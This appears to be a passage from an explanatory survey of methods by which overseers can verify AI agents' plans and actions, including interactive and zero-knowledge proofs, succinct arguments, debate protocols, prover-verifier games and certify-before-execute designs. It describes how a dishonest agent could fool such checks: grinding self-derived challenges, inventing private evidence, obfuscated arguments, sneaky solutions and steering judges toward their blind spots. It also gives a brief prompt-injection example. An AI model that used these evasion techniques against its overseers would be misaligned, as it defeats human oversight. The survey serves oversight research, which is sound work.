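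Their own protocol is doubly efficient, meaning that proving is feasible and checking is much faster than doing the computation. It treats the computation as a circuit with layers of gates. The prover makes a claim about the output, and sum-check reduces it to a claim about the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the layer below. This step repeats layer by layer until the claim is about the input, which the checker can examine directly. The prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates. The checker's time depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, and grows only slowly with the number of gates.

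This doesn't immediately help with long plans. If a circuit simulates a plan one action at a time, a million actions need at least a million layers, and the checker saves no work. But if the agent also writes down the state after every step, as in the time/state descriptions from an earlier section, the circuit can test all the steps at once and combine the results in pairs. This takes only about 20 layers on top of those for testing a step. The checker still has to read a million states. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, it could skip this too if it had a reliable way to look up values of the polynomial that encodes the list of states. Succinct arguments, described below, provide one.

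### A solver that answers the checker's questions

Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* that nobody used these protocols in practice because the provers were naive. They built a better prover using binary decision diagrams (BDDs). Many solvers already use BDDs, which can also describe the sets in unsolvability certificates.

A BDD can also be read as a polynomial. If a test on x leads to branch u when x is false and to branch v when x is true, its polynomial is (1 − x)u + xv. The prover can evaluate the polynomial for any numerical inputs by working through the diagram once from the bottom up. For the BDD that tests whether an even number of 20 switches are on, this takes 39 small calculations, one per test, although there are more than a million assignments. Couillard and colleagues also found that the intermediate steps of the usual algorithm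 for combining two BDDs produce the other polynomials the protocol needs, so a solver generates them while it works out the answer.

Couillard and colleagues' program, blic, solved 96 of 172 benchmark formulas within ten minutes each. Three established solvers solved 98, 91 and 87, but the latest version of the one that solved 98 doesn't produce certificates. They report a proving overhead of 2.8 times over computing the BDDs. The chance that the checker would accept a false result was at most about one in 800 million, and a second run squares that bound. The checker's code is only about 400 lines long.

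They also compared blic with PGBDDQ, another BDD-based solver that writes conventional proofs, on formulas that describe a domino-placing game:

| Game size | Solving and proving, blic | PGBDDQ | Data for the checker, blic | PGBDDQ | Checking, blic | PGBDDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.67 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB | 0.01 s | 3.8 s |
| 25 | 1.56 s | 261 s | 24 MiB | 567 MiB | 0.14 s | 239 s |
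| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB | 0.95 s | 5,141 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGBDDQ, because PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slower language, and PGBDDQ writes its proofs as text. But blic checked the largest game in less than a second, while PGBDDQ's checker took almost an hour and a half. The programming language alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

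The method needs BDDs of manageable size, and BDD-based solvers tend to do badly when there are many variables. Couillard and colleagues leave open whether modern SAT solvers could answer a checker's questions as efficiently. They tested the method on logic formulas, so how well it would work on planning tasks is also unknown.

### Proving that a plan exists without showing it

A prover may want to keep its plan secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Classical Planning Problems* (Corrêa, Büchner and Christen, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who sells plans. Alice won't pay until she knows that he has one, and Bob won't show it to her until she pays. A zero-knowledge proof lets Bob convince her that he has a plan without revealing anything else.

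Their protocol works as follows:

1. Bob disguises the planning task. He pads the actions so that they all look alike, renames the variables at random and randomly swaps true and false. He also adds actions that do nothing, so that the plan's length doesn't give anything away.
2. He commits to the disguised task, the plan and the state after each step. A commitment works like a locked box, because Alice can't see inside and Bob can't change the contents.
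3. Alice flips a coin. If it lands heads, Bob reveals how he disguised the task, and she checks that it is really her task.
4. If it lands tails, Bob opens the first and last states, and Alice picks one step at random. He opens that action and the states before and after it, and she checks that the step is legal.

Alice never sees both the disguise and a step, so she can't tell which real action she has checked. She could even produce a convincing record of the exchange without Bob by choosing the coin flip and the step in advance, then inventing one legal step. She therefore can't learn anything about the plan from the record.

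Bob can cheat with a plan that contains a single illegal step. Disguising a plan of 98 actions adds one action at the start and one at the end, for a total of 100 steps. Alice then has only a 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.5%, chance of catching the illegal step each time they run the protocol. To reduce Bob's chance of success to below one in a billion, they have to run it 4,135 times, with a new disguise each time. An overseer who is allowed to see the plan can simulate its 98 actions once and be certain, so the protocol is useful for secrecy but doesn't save time.

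It also works only for plans of polynomial length. Every problem in PSPACE has a zero-knowledge proof if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. But as Corrêa and colleagues point out, the known protocols for problems outside NP need very powerful provers.

### Making one illegal step show up almost everywhere

Alice's low chance of success is the familiar problem with random spot checks. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) solves it by encoding the list of states so that one error affects most of the entries. The checker then has to read only a few entries.

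For example, the plan for the 20-variable binary counter visits 1,048,576 states, and if we read each state as a number, the list should be 0, 1, 2 and so on. For any list the agent might have, there is exactly one polynomial s of degree 1,048,575 or less such that s(t) is the state after t steps. The agent calculates s, modulo a large prime, at eight times as many points as there are states and puts the values in a table.

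A legal step adds one to the number. The polynomial D(X) = s(X + 1) − s(X) − 1 is therefore zero at every legal step, and its degree is at most 1,048,574. If all 1,048,575 steps are legal, D has more zeros than a nonzero polynomial of its degree can have, so it must be zero everywhere. If one step is illegal, D can be zero at no more than 1,048,574 points, which is less than an eighth of the table.

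The checker picks a random pair of neighbouring entries and tests whether they differ by one. If the plan contains an illegal step, this test fails with probability at least 7/8. With 30 random pairs, the chance of missing the error is below 10⁻²⁷. The checker also reads the first and last states to confirm that the plan starts and ends in the right place.

Most planning tasks need more complicated equations than "add one", but the principle is the same. PCP systems also include a second random test to check that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree. Without this test, the agent could submit a table that adds one at every point except one, where it skips a thousand numbers.

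### Committing to the table and replacing the questions

The table is longer than the plan, so the agent should keep it and send only the entries the checker asks for. But the agent could then make up entries to suit the requests. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. With a good hash function, nobody can find two inputs that have the same fingerprint.

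The agent computes the fingerprint of each table entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until a single fingerprint, the root, is left. For the counter's 8,388,608 entries, this takes 23 levels. The agent sends the root before it learns the questions. To reveal an entry later, it sends the entry and the 23 fingerprints that the checker needs to recompute the root. If the agent has changed the entry, the recomputed root won't match the one it sent earlier.

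Each entry then takes less than 750 bytes, and the 30 pairs together about 45 kilobytes. The full list of states would take 2.6 megabytes. For a similar counter with a trillion steps, the pairs would need about 83 kilobytes and the list 5.5 terabytes. The second test makes the proof larger, but its size also grows slowly with the length of the plan.

In 1994, Silvio Micali showed how to make these proofs non-interactive. The agent hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the result to choose the questions, which a verifier would otherwise pick at random. It then publishes the root and the answers as one document, and anyone can repeat the hashing to check that it used the right questions. Such a document is called a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, or SNARK.

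An agent that derives its own questions can also discard unfavorable ones. In the sum-check example, most false first messages have about a 1% chance of a lucky challenge, so the agent could secretly try different messages until one got such a challenge. Published proofs therefore need much smaller error chances than live conversations. An error chance of one in a billion may be enough when an overseer asks the questions and stops after one failure, but not when an agent can make a billion attempts per second.

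Computer scientists say "argument" instead of "proof" because the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. The checker would accept some documents for false claims, but finding one should take far too long. Short arguments therefore don't contradict the guess-and-check limit, which assumes that the checker rejects every document for a false claim. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that earlier work cast serious doubt on whether any concrete hash function can fully replace random questions.

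### The agent still pays for every step

To build the table, the agent has to simulate the whole plan, record every state and calculate eight times as many values. A succinct argument shortens the checking but not the planning or the simulation. Suppose proving takes 1,000 times as long as simulating. At a billion simulated steps per second, the agent could prove the 20-variable counter's plan in about a second, but the 64-variable counter's plan would take 585,000 years. The macro check is far faster for that plan because it uses the plan's pattern, which this kind of argument doesn't use.

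Succinct arguments are therefore most useful for plans that are long enough to burden the overseer, short enough for the agent to simulate, and too irregular for macros. The proof can even be shorter than any description of the plan. In the modified counter where the agent chooses the value of y at every step, most 20-digit plans take about 131 kilobytes to describe. A proof could still be only 45 kilobytes, because it establishes that the committed plan works without containing the plan. The overseer still has to make sure that the agent carries out this plan. For example, the agent could also commit to its actions and open each commitment just before it acts.

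The agent could also run a certificate checker itself and send the overseer a short argument that the checker accepted the certificate. The overseer would then not need the certificate or the hours it might take to check it. One certificate in the last section, showing that a task has no plan, took up 19.2 GiB.

Proofs can be even smaller than in the counter example. In Jens Groth's 2016 system, a proof is three points on elliptic curves, about 200 bytes in total, however long the computation is. But each program needs its own setup data, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers used to generate that data can forge proofs.

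### Cryptographic certificates for an agent's actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching such arguments to AI agents' actions, like booking a flight, approving an invoice or deploying code. A digital signature shows who sent a request, and a log helps people reconstruct what happened, but neither shows in advance that an action follows the rules.

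The overseer first writes the rules as a logical formula, and a compiler turns it into polynomials. In Gabbay's translation, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. "a = b" becomes (a − b)². "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if at least one factor is.

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches the order and the money goes to account 17 or account 42. The rule becomes:

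(amount − order)² + (account − 17)² × (account − 42)² = 0

If the agent plans to pay 500 to account 42 for an order of 500, the left side is 0. If it changes the amount to 510, the left side is 100, so the payment breaks the rule.

The translation can also handle recursive computations if the agent supplies the intermediate results. To prove that 2² = 4, the agent submits a table with 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each later entry points to the one it was calculated from. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails, even though the statement is true, because the entry it points to is missing. The size of the table depends on how the agent calculates. For 2⁶⁴, multiplying by 2 each time takes 65 entries, while repeated squaring takes eight.

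A complete certificate names the policy, the compiler version, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, and the approved key and settings of the proof system. It also contains the proof. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. It doesn't need to trust the agent, inspect it or repeat its computation.

The agent can keep some of its data private, since the proof shows only that data satisfying the rule exists. But if the rule requires only "a matching purchase order" and the order is private, the agent could invent one. The rule would have to require something the agent can't make up, such as an order with a manager's digital signature.

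Zero-knowledge virtual machines, such as Cairo, RISC Zero and Jolt, can also produce these proofs. They generate a receipt showing that an ordinary program ran correctly, so nobody has to translate the rules into logic. For example, an overseer could ask for a receipt showing that a verified plan validator accepted the agent's plan.

Gabbay's paper is a proposal and doesn't include a working system. It leaves for later how to write and audit the rules, how to verify the compiler, and how much computation proving would take. A certificate also can't show that the rules are the right ones. For example, an agent that pays 500 to account 42 for an unnecessary order can still prove that it followed the invoice rule.

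## Plans that only people can judge

The invoice rule doesn't define which orders are unnecessary, so a person has to judge that. Plans to draft a contract or run a research project have the same problem. People can often tell whether one part of such a plan is good when they look at it closely, but nobody has a formal specification that a program could test. The check therefore has to end with a human judgement, and people are slow, expensive and make mistakes.

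Suppose an agent plans to find out whether caffeine helps students learn. It will collect studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. A program can check the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, and there may be hundreds of studies.

### Why the strongest interactive proofs don't carry over

With the interactive proofs in the last section, a checker can verify an enormous computation by asking a few questions, but the method needs a formula. In the sum-check example, the checker finished by evaluating "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" at 5, 7 and 2. Nobody has a formula for "this study has a clear flaw", and a person can't take the formula's place because they can't give an opinion at x₁ = 5.

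Researchers therefore model human judgement as a black box, or oracle. The checker can ask it questions but can't look inside. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that IP = PSPACE and the main theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs are false for computations that can consult a black box.

Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. Random spot checks would usually miss a single bad passage, just as they miss a single illegal step in a long plan. The agent that wrote the contract could point out the bad passage, but a dishonest agent won't. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient proof system with a single prover can handle all computations of this kind.

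A second AI system that gains from exposing flaws in the first one's work can help. It reads the whole contract and points to the bad passage, so the lawyer reads only that passage.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question or proposed action. Each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins the zero-sum game.

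"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only a small question about passports instead of comparing every destination. A debater who drops an argument and starts another, for instance by proposing Hawaii, loses. The debate follows only one line of argument, so it is good evidence about the whole question only if both sides choose their strongest replies.

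The same method can narrow down a dispute about a long plan. Suppose Alice claims to know where a plan with 1,024 steps leads. She describes the situation after step 512 and after step 1,024. If her description of the end is false, she is wrong about at least one half of the plan, and Bob says which. Alice then describes the situation in the middle of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks only that one. For the 64-variable binary counter, 64 rounds would be enough.

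Irving and colleagues also analysed debate mathematically, with a polynomial-time program in place of the human judge. Alice wins if she can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. The quantified formulas in the last section follow the same pattern. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE. The proof still works if the judge is a black box, because it only needs the judge to answer ordinary questions.

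The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last question right. Applying it to real systems also requires that lying be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say it has to be tested separately in each setting. The halving method works only if the outcome of each step is certain. For an agent that acts in the world, they suggest one debate per action, since each action may depend on what happened after the previous one.

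"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Making honesty affordable

If the honest debater needs unlimited computing power, it might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system can do. In doubly efficient debate, the honest side does little more work than it would need to solve the problem, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The basic version works like this:

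1. Alice writes out her plan, her argument for it and every step of carrying it out, including her prediction of each human judgement along the way.
2. Bob names one line that he considers wrong and the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that line. If it is a matter of opinion, a person decides.

The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long Alice's argument is.

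People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice predicts probabilities. In the caffeine example, she might leave out a study because she expects three quarters of people to say it has a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the overseer asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This version works well only if small errors in the individual probabilities have little effect on the final result. The average answer in a survey has this property, but whether an odd number of people answered "yes" does not, because one mistaken answer reverses it. A number K limits how many times larger the error in the result can be than the errors in the probabilities. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With K = 1, the protocol as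 printed requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed line, because it has to detect differences of 1/600 in people's opinions. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs like this, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

Doubly efficient debate also assumes that both systems can predict human judgements very accurately, and that people could verify the whole argument given time to read it. Alice must write out that argument in full, so the method saves the judge's time but doesn't shorten the plan.

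### Errors that neither side can find

Debate would take less work if Alice could state only her main claims and expand whichever one Bob disputes. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a long case that contains an error neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

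Suppose x is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. One of these claims is false. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that x isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Bob has to guess which range to dispute. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After ten rounds, the chance that he has picked the range containing a factor every time is one in ten billion. The judge almost certainly ends up checking a true claim, so Alice wins.

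An agent could defend a bad plan in the same way. Both systems might have learned from experience that such projects fail, but every stage of this one looks fine and neither can identify where it will go wrong.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she got the direction right, her reward is larger the further off he was.

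In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she probably picks a true claim, and his estimate for it is only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that claim's range in the same way, he is off by about one point in the next round. She earns very little, so the trick is no longer worth using.

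An honest Alice can fail too. Suppose all ten claims are true, the conclusion needs every one of them, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates. She can again show only a small error. The protocol can't distinguish a sound argument that depends on every part from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For code, she could supply many tests, so that the case for the program holds even if one or two of them prove little.

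Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins if she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part. They also prove that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average over many questions, even if her argument is unstable. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the proven bound on the extra amount grows as 2³ᵏ for a claim with k parts. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion, so each claim must have only a few. A July 2026 revision corrects an error that the definition of stability caused in the first version of the main theorem.

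### How much an argument depends on each part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Suppose Alice makes a claim that is true if most of the 99 published studies on a topic support it, and she says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a study that doesn't support the claim.

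If Alice says that only 50 studies support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. They measure this with fractional block sensitivity, ρ. For each way Alice might combine the parts, a standard calculation gives ρ and how often Bob should pick each part to have at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

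Each study may itself need an argument with 99 parts. Over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom, and a person judges the one that Bob reaches:

| What the conclusion requires at each level | ρ | Chance of reaching a false claim after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| a majority, and Alice claims 66 of 99 | about 4 | at least 1 in 64 |
| a majority, and Alice claims 50 of 99 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
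| all 99 parts | 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 |

In the case with 66 studies, 293 repetitions give at least a 99% chance of exposing a lie. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives this guarantee for each question separately. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

This is a problem for many plans, because a plan often fails if a single step fails. Suppose a plan of 1,024 steps has one bad step, and we check the plan by halving it ten times. The plan works only if both halves work, so ρ is 2 at each level. Bob's chance of reaching the bad step is then 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, no better than picking a step at random. The original halving method does better only if Bob knows where the bad step is.

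Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. With d levels, any such protocol needs about ρᵈ judgements to find the flaw reliably. This count includes the debaters' predictions of what people would say, so a few human judgements may be enough if Bob is willing to predict the rest.

An overseer can instead ask for plans with more slack, such as backups for important steps or several independent reasons to expect success. If all 66 studies use the same faulty data, they aren't independent and amount to a single piece of evidence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem. It also points out that most real arguments have at least one fragile point. For example, an agent that misunderstands the question may get everything after that wrong.

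### Doing without the second system

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and have the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. If the same company trained both on the same data, they might share a blind spot or learn to cooperate.

They show that one system is enough if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose the lawyer's verdict on the contract would change only if at least 5% of the passages were bad. If the agent falsely claims that the contract is acceptable, a random sample of 100 passages will include a bad one at least 99.4% of the time. The check is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the agent could change its story. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the agent commit to its answers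 in advance with short summaries, like the fingerprints in the last section. A separate proof covers the parts of the computation that don't involve human judgement.

Requiring robustness excludes cases like a contract that one bad passage would ruin, just as requiring stability does in prover-estimator debate. For such cases, debate with an opponent who can find the flaw is still the better method.

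### When the judge is wrong

Debate makes a whole dispute depend on a few small questions, which saves the judge time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any problem debate can settle, the number of places in the transcript the judge has to check need grow only logarithmically with the size of the problem. But the debaters choose which questions the judge sees. If people reliably get some kind of question wrong, a system trained to win debates may learn to steer the debate towards such questions.

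*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Repeating checks helps if the mistakes are random, but not if everyone makes the same one. UK AISI lists such systematic errors as a major unsolved problem for debate.

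Experiments give debate some support. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, several studies found that human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most positive results come from tests where the judge couldn't see the source material. In a typical test, the debaters can quote from a story that the judge hasn't read, and a quotation can settle the question. Judging is much harder when the judge can read the whole argument but struggles to follow it. A debater with the wrong answer can also win by being more convincing.

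*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection. The theory of debate mostly treats the AI as a faster computer, but the AI's advantage may come more from facts it has learned that people haven't. If an agent rejects a material because it has learned from millions of examples that similar ones crack, there may be no chain of small steps that would convince a judge.

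### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to explain itself so clearly that a weaker checker can spot mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

A model trained only to get the right answers became accurate, but its solutions grew long and, later in training, largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

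They then trained two models against each other over several rounds. The prover, a large model, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

People judged the helpful solutions more accurately and faster as the rounds went on, even though only the small verifier took part in training. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote before training and were correct much more often. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

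Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool. The researchers don't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

The clearer solutions were less often correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They tried to avoid this loss by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution to make it easy to check, but must keep the solver's answer.

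| Model in Kim and Lee's experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

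The translator's job would be harder for plans than for maths. In maths, an ordinary program can confirm that the translation gives the same final answer. With a plan, the overseer also needs to know that the agent will carry out the clear version rather than the original. Both experiments also used problems with known answers, so the researchers could tell the models during training which solutions were correct. For plans that only people can judge, people would have to supply those labels, and if they can be fooled, training would reward plans that fool them.

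### Could people check the plan of a far more capable system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that no plan from a highly capable AI would be both powerful enough to remove the danger from other such systems and simple enough for people to check before using it. He reasoned that people would have to predict the plan's effects on the world, and that an AI whose plan they needed would understand those effects far better than they did.

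Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, are more hopeful because they would have people check proofs instead of plans. An AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and the program that checks the proof can be tiny. They mention one that takes only 300 lines of Python. As with other certificates, people then don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

These two views conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that people, with help from AI, can formally specify what a system must and must not do. That seems realistic for their example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. They acknowledge that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is more complex and suggest starting with easier ones. Yudkowsky's argument applies when no such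 specification exists and people have to judge a plan's consequences themselves. A proof checker doesn't help them do this, because it can only confirm that a plan meets a given specification.

Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples fall in between. They want machines that make DNA to refuse any job that lacks a proof that the product is safe. The proof would need a formal definition of "safe for humans" and a world model of how the product affects the body, and nobody has either in enough detail. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made before their paper, warning that a proof about a real-world AI might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories.

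Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a finite system has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This holds within the formal model, but it doesn't limit how long a proof can be. As earlier sections showed, some true claims about small planning tasks probably have no certificate short enough to check.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, rejects the more general assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The halting problem supports his view. Anyone can write a program that stops, and "the program stops" is a clear specification, but no algorithm can check every program for this. Problems in NP may give the opposite impression because they are defined as problems whose solutions are easy to check.

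One reply is that the overseer can reject any solution that comes without a proof, which works well for formal claims. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the original debate proposal, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of practical research and development. But engineers can usually test a prototype, whereas a decisive plan may allow only one attempt, so its overseers would have to rely on argument alone.

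Debate needs no formal specification, but it assumes that a dispute over a plan can be reduced to small questions that people answer correctly. This seems plausible for a contract, since lawyers already judge single passages. It is much less clear for a plan to change how a whole society works, because each part may look harmless and do damage only in combination with the others. Researchers could test this with plans containing flaws that they know about but the judges don't. The experiments described here used handwritten digits, school maths and questions about texts, so they provide little evidence about plans to change a society.

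## Making an agent prove its plan or action before it acts

Many of an AI agent's actions fall under rules that people can write formally, such as spending limits and access rights, although people still have to judge a plan to change a society. An overseer can build a check for the formal rules into the software that carries out the agent's actions, so that no action runs without an accepted proof that it follows them. Computer scientists developed this arrangement in the 1990s for programs from untrusted sources.

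### Programs that carry a proof

Some programs would run faster inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, but a faulty or malicious program there could damage everything else on the computer. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes a way to accept such programs safely:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each.
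2. The producer writes the program and adds an invariant to each loop.
3. A simple tool goes through the code and generates a logical statement, the verification condition. If this statement is true, the program follows the policy.
4. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof with the program.
5. The receiving computer generates the statement again from the code it received, checks the proof against it, and runs the program.

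The last step prevents the producer from proving an easier statement instead. It also protects the owner if somebody changes the code in transit. Such a change usually alters the statement too, so the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the changed program is still safe. The owner therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program.

One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the numbers in a list. Its loop invariant is that one part of the processor's memory holds a properly formed list and another holds an integer. The producer has to prove this invariant and show that the result is an integer. The proof guarantees that the function reads only memory it is allowed to read, but not that the total is right, so a function that always returned 0 would also pass.

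The computer checks the proof once and can then run the program repeatedly without further checks. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee tried the method on programs that filter network traffic and said the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

### Plans as programs

A planner usually writes its plan in a planning language, and other software then interprets the plan or translates it into executable code. A validator like VAL can confirm that the plan is correct, but a translation mistake could still make a robot do something else. *Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by turning the plan itself into a program with a checked proof. It uses Agda, a language similar to Lean, where a program's type can state what the program achieves.

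For the three toy blocks from the first section, the type would be "takes a state with C on A, and A and B on the table, to a state with A on B and B on C". Each move is a small function with its own precondition and effect. Agda accepts the plan only if each move's precondition holds after the moves before it and the plan ends in the state given in the type, so it would reject the version with the last two moves swapped.

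*Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) develops a logic specifically for plans and proves in Agda that the logic is sound. It also provides a library that automatically converts a planner's output into an Agda proof. Producing such a proof for an explicit plan is much easier than proving that a program with loops is safe, because the plan already determines which facts are true at each step.

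These proofs rely on a world model in which every action has a known effect, but an agent that searches a database or books a hotel can't know in advance what it will get back.

### Certifying the whole plan

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) argues that agents in fields such as finance should submit a complete plan before they act. In its design, a generator, typically a language model, proposes a trace, which is a structured record of the intended steps with the supporting evidence and approvals. A checker compares the trace with the rules and either issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes it to a person or a stronger checker. An executor carries out only certified traces.

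One example used to justify checking whole traces is a protected database with a privacy rule that allows at most five queries within a certain period. An agent that makes six in that period breaks the rule, but a checker that looked at each query separately would accept all six, because each is permitted on its own.

The design rests on four axioms:

- The rules divide all possible traces into permitted and forbidden ones.
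- The checker certifies only permitted traces.
- The executor runs only certified traces.
- The actual run must match the certified trace closely enough to remain permitted. If it doesn't, the system has to stop, undo its work or ask for help before it does anything irreversible.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove from these axioms that everything the agent does is permitted. The proof takes a few lines because the axioms assume the hard parts. For example, a certificate in their design may have to show that a manager approved a payment, but the agent could change the account number after the approval. The researchers suggest tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact trace and giving it an expiry date, but somebody still has to build a checker that gets all such details right.

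Even a sound checker can be too strict. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, of which 80 are permitted, and the checker certifies 65 of the permitted plans and none of the forbidden ones. The agent can then carry out 65% of its plans, and the checker has wrongly blocked 15%. If the checker also certified five forbidden plans, the agent could carry out 70%, but one in 14 of those would break the rules. Liu Yanglet and colleagues propose measuring all these rates, but their paper has no experiments and so gives no values for a real agent.

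The fourth axiom makes the design awkward when something unexpected happens. If the agent wants to repeat a failed database query, the extra query isn't in the certified trace, so the agent has to stop and submit a new trace. For long jobs, Liu Yanglet and colleagues would let the agent get certificates in stages, each before the next irreversible action. With very short stages, this amounts to checking each action separately.

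Checking each action separately can also enforce the limit of five queries, as long as the checker keeps count and refuses the sixth. The agent might then have to stop partway through the job, whereas a checker that examined the whole plan would have refused the plan before the first query.

### Plans written before the agent reads anything

Fixing the plan in advance also helps protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions such as "forward all invoices to this address" in an email or web page that the agent reads. A plan that was complete before the agent read the attacker's text can't contain those instructions.

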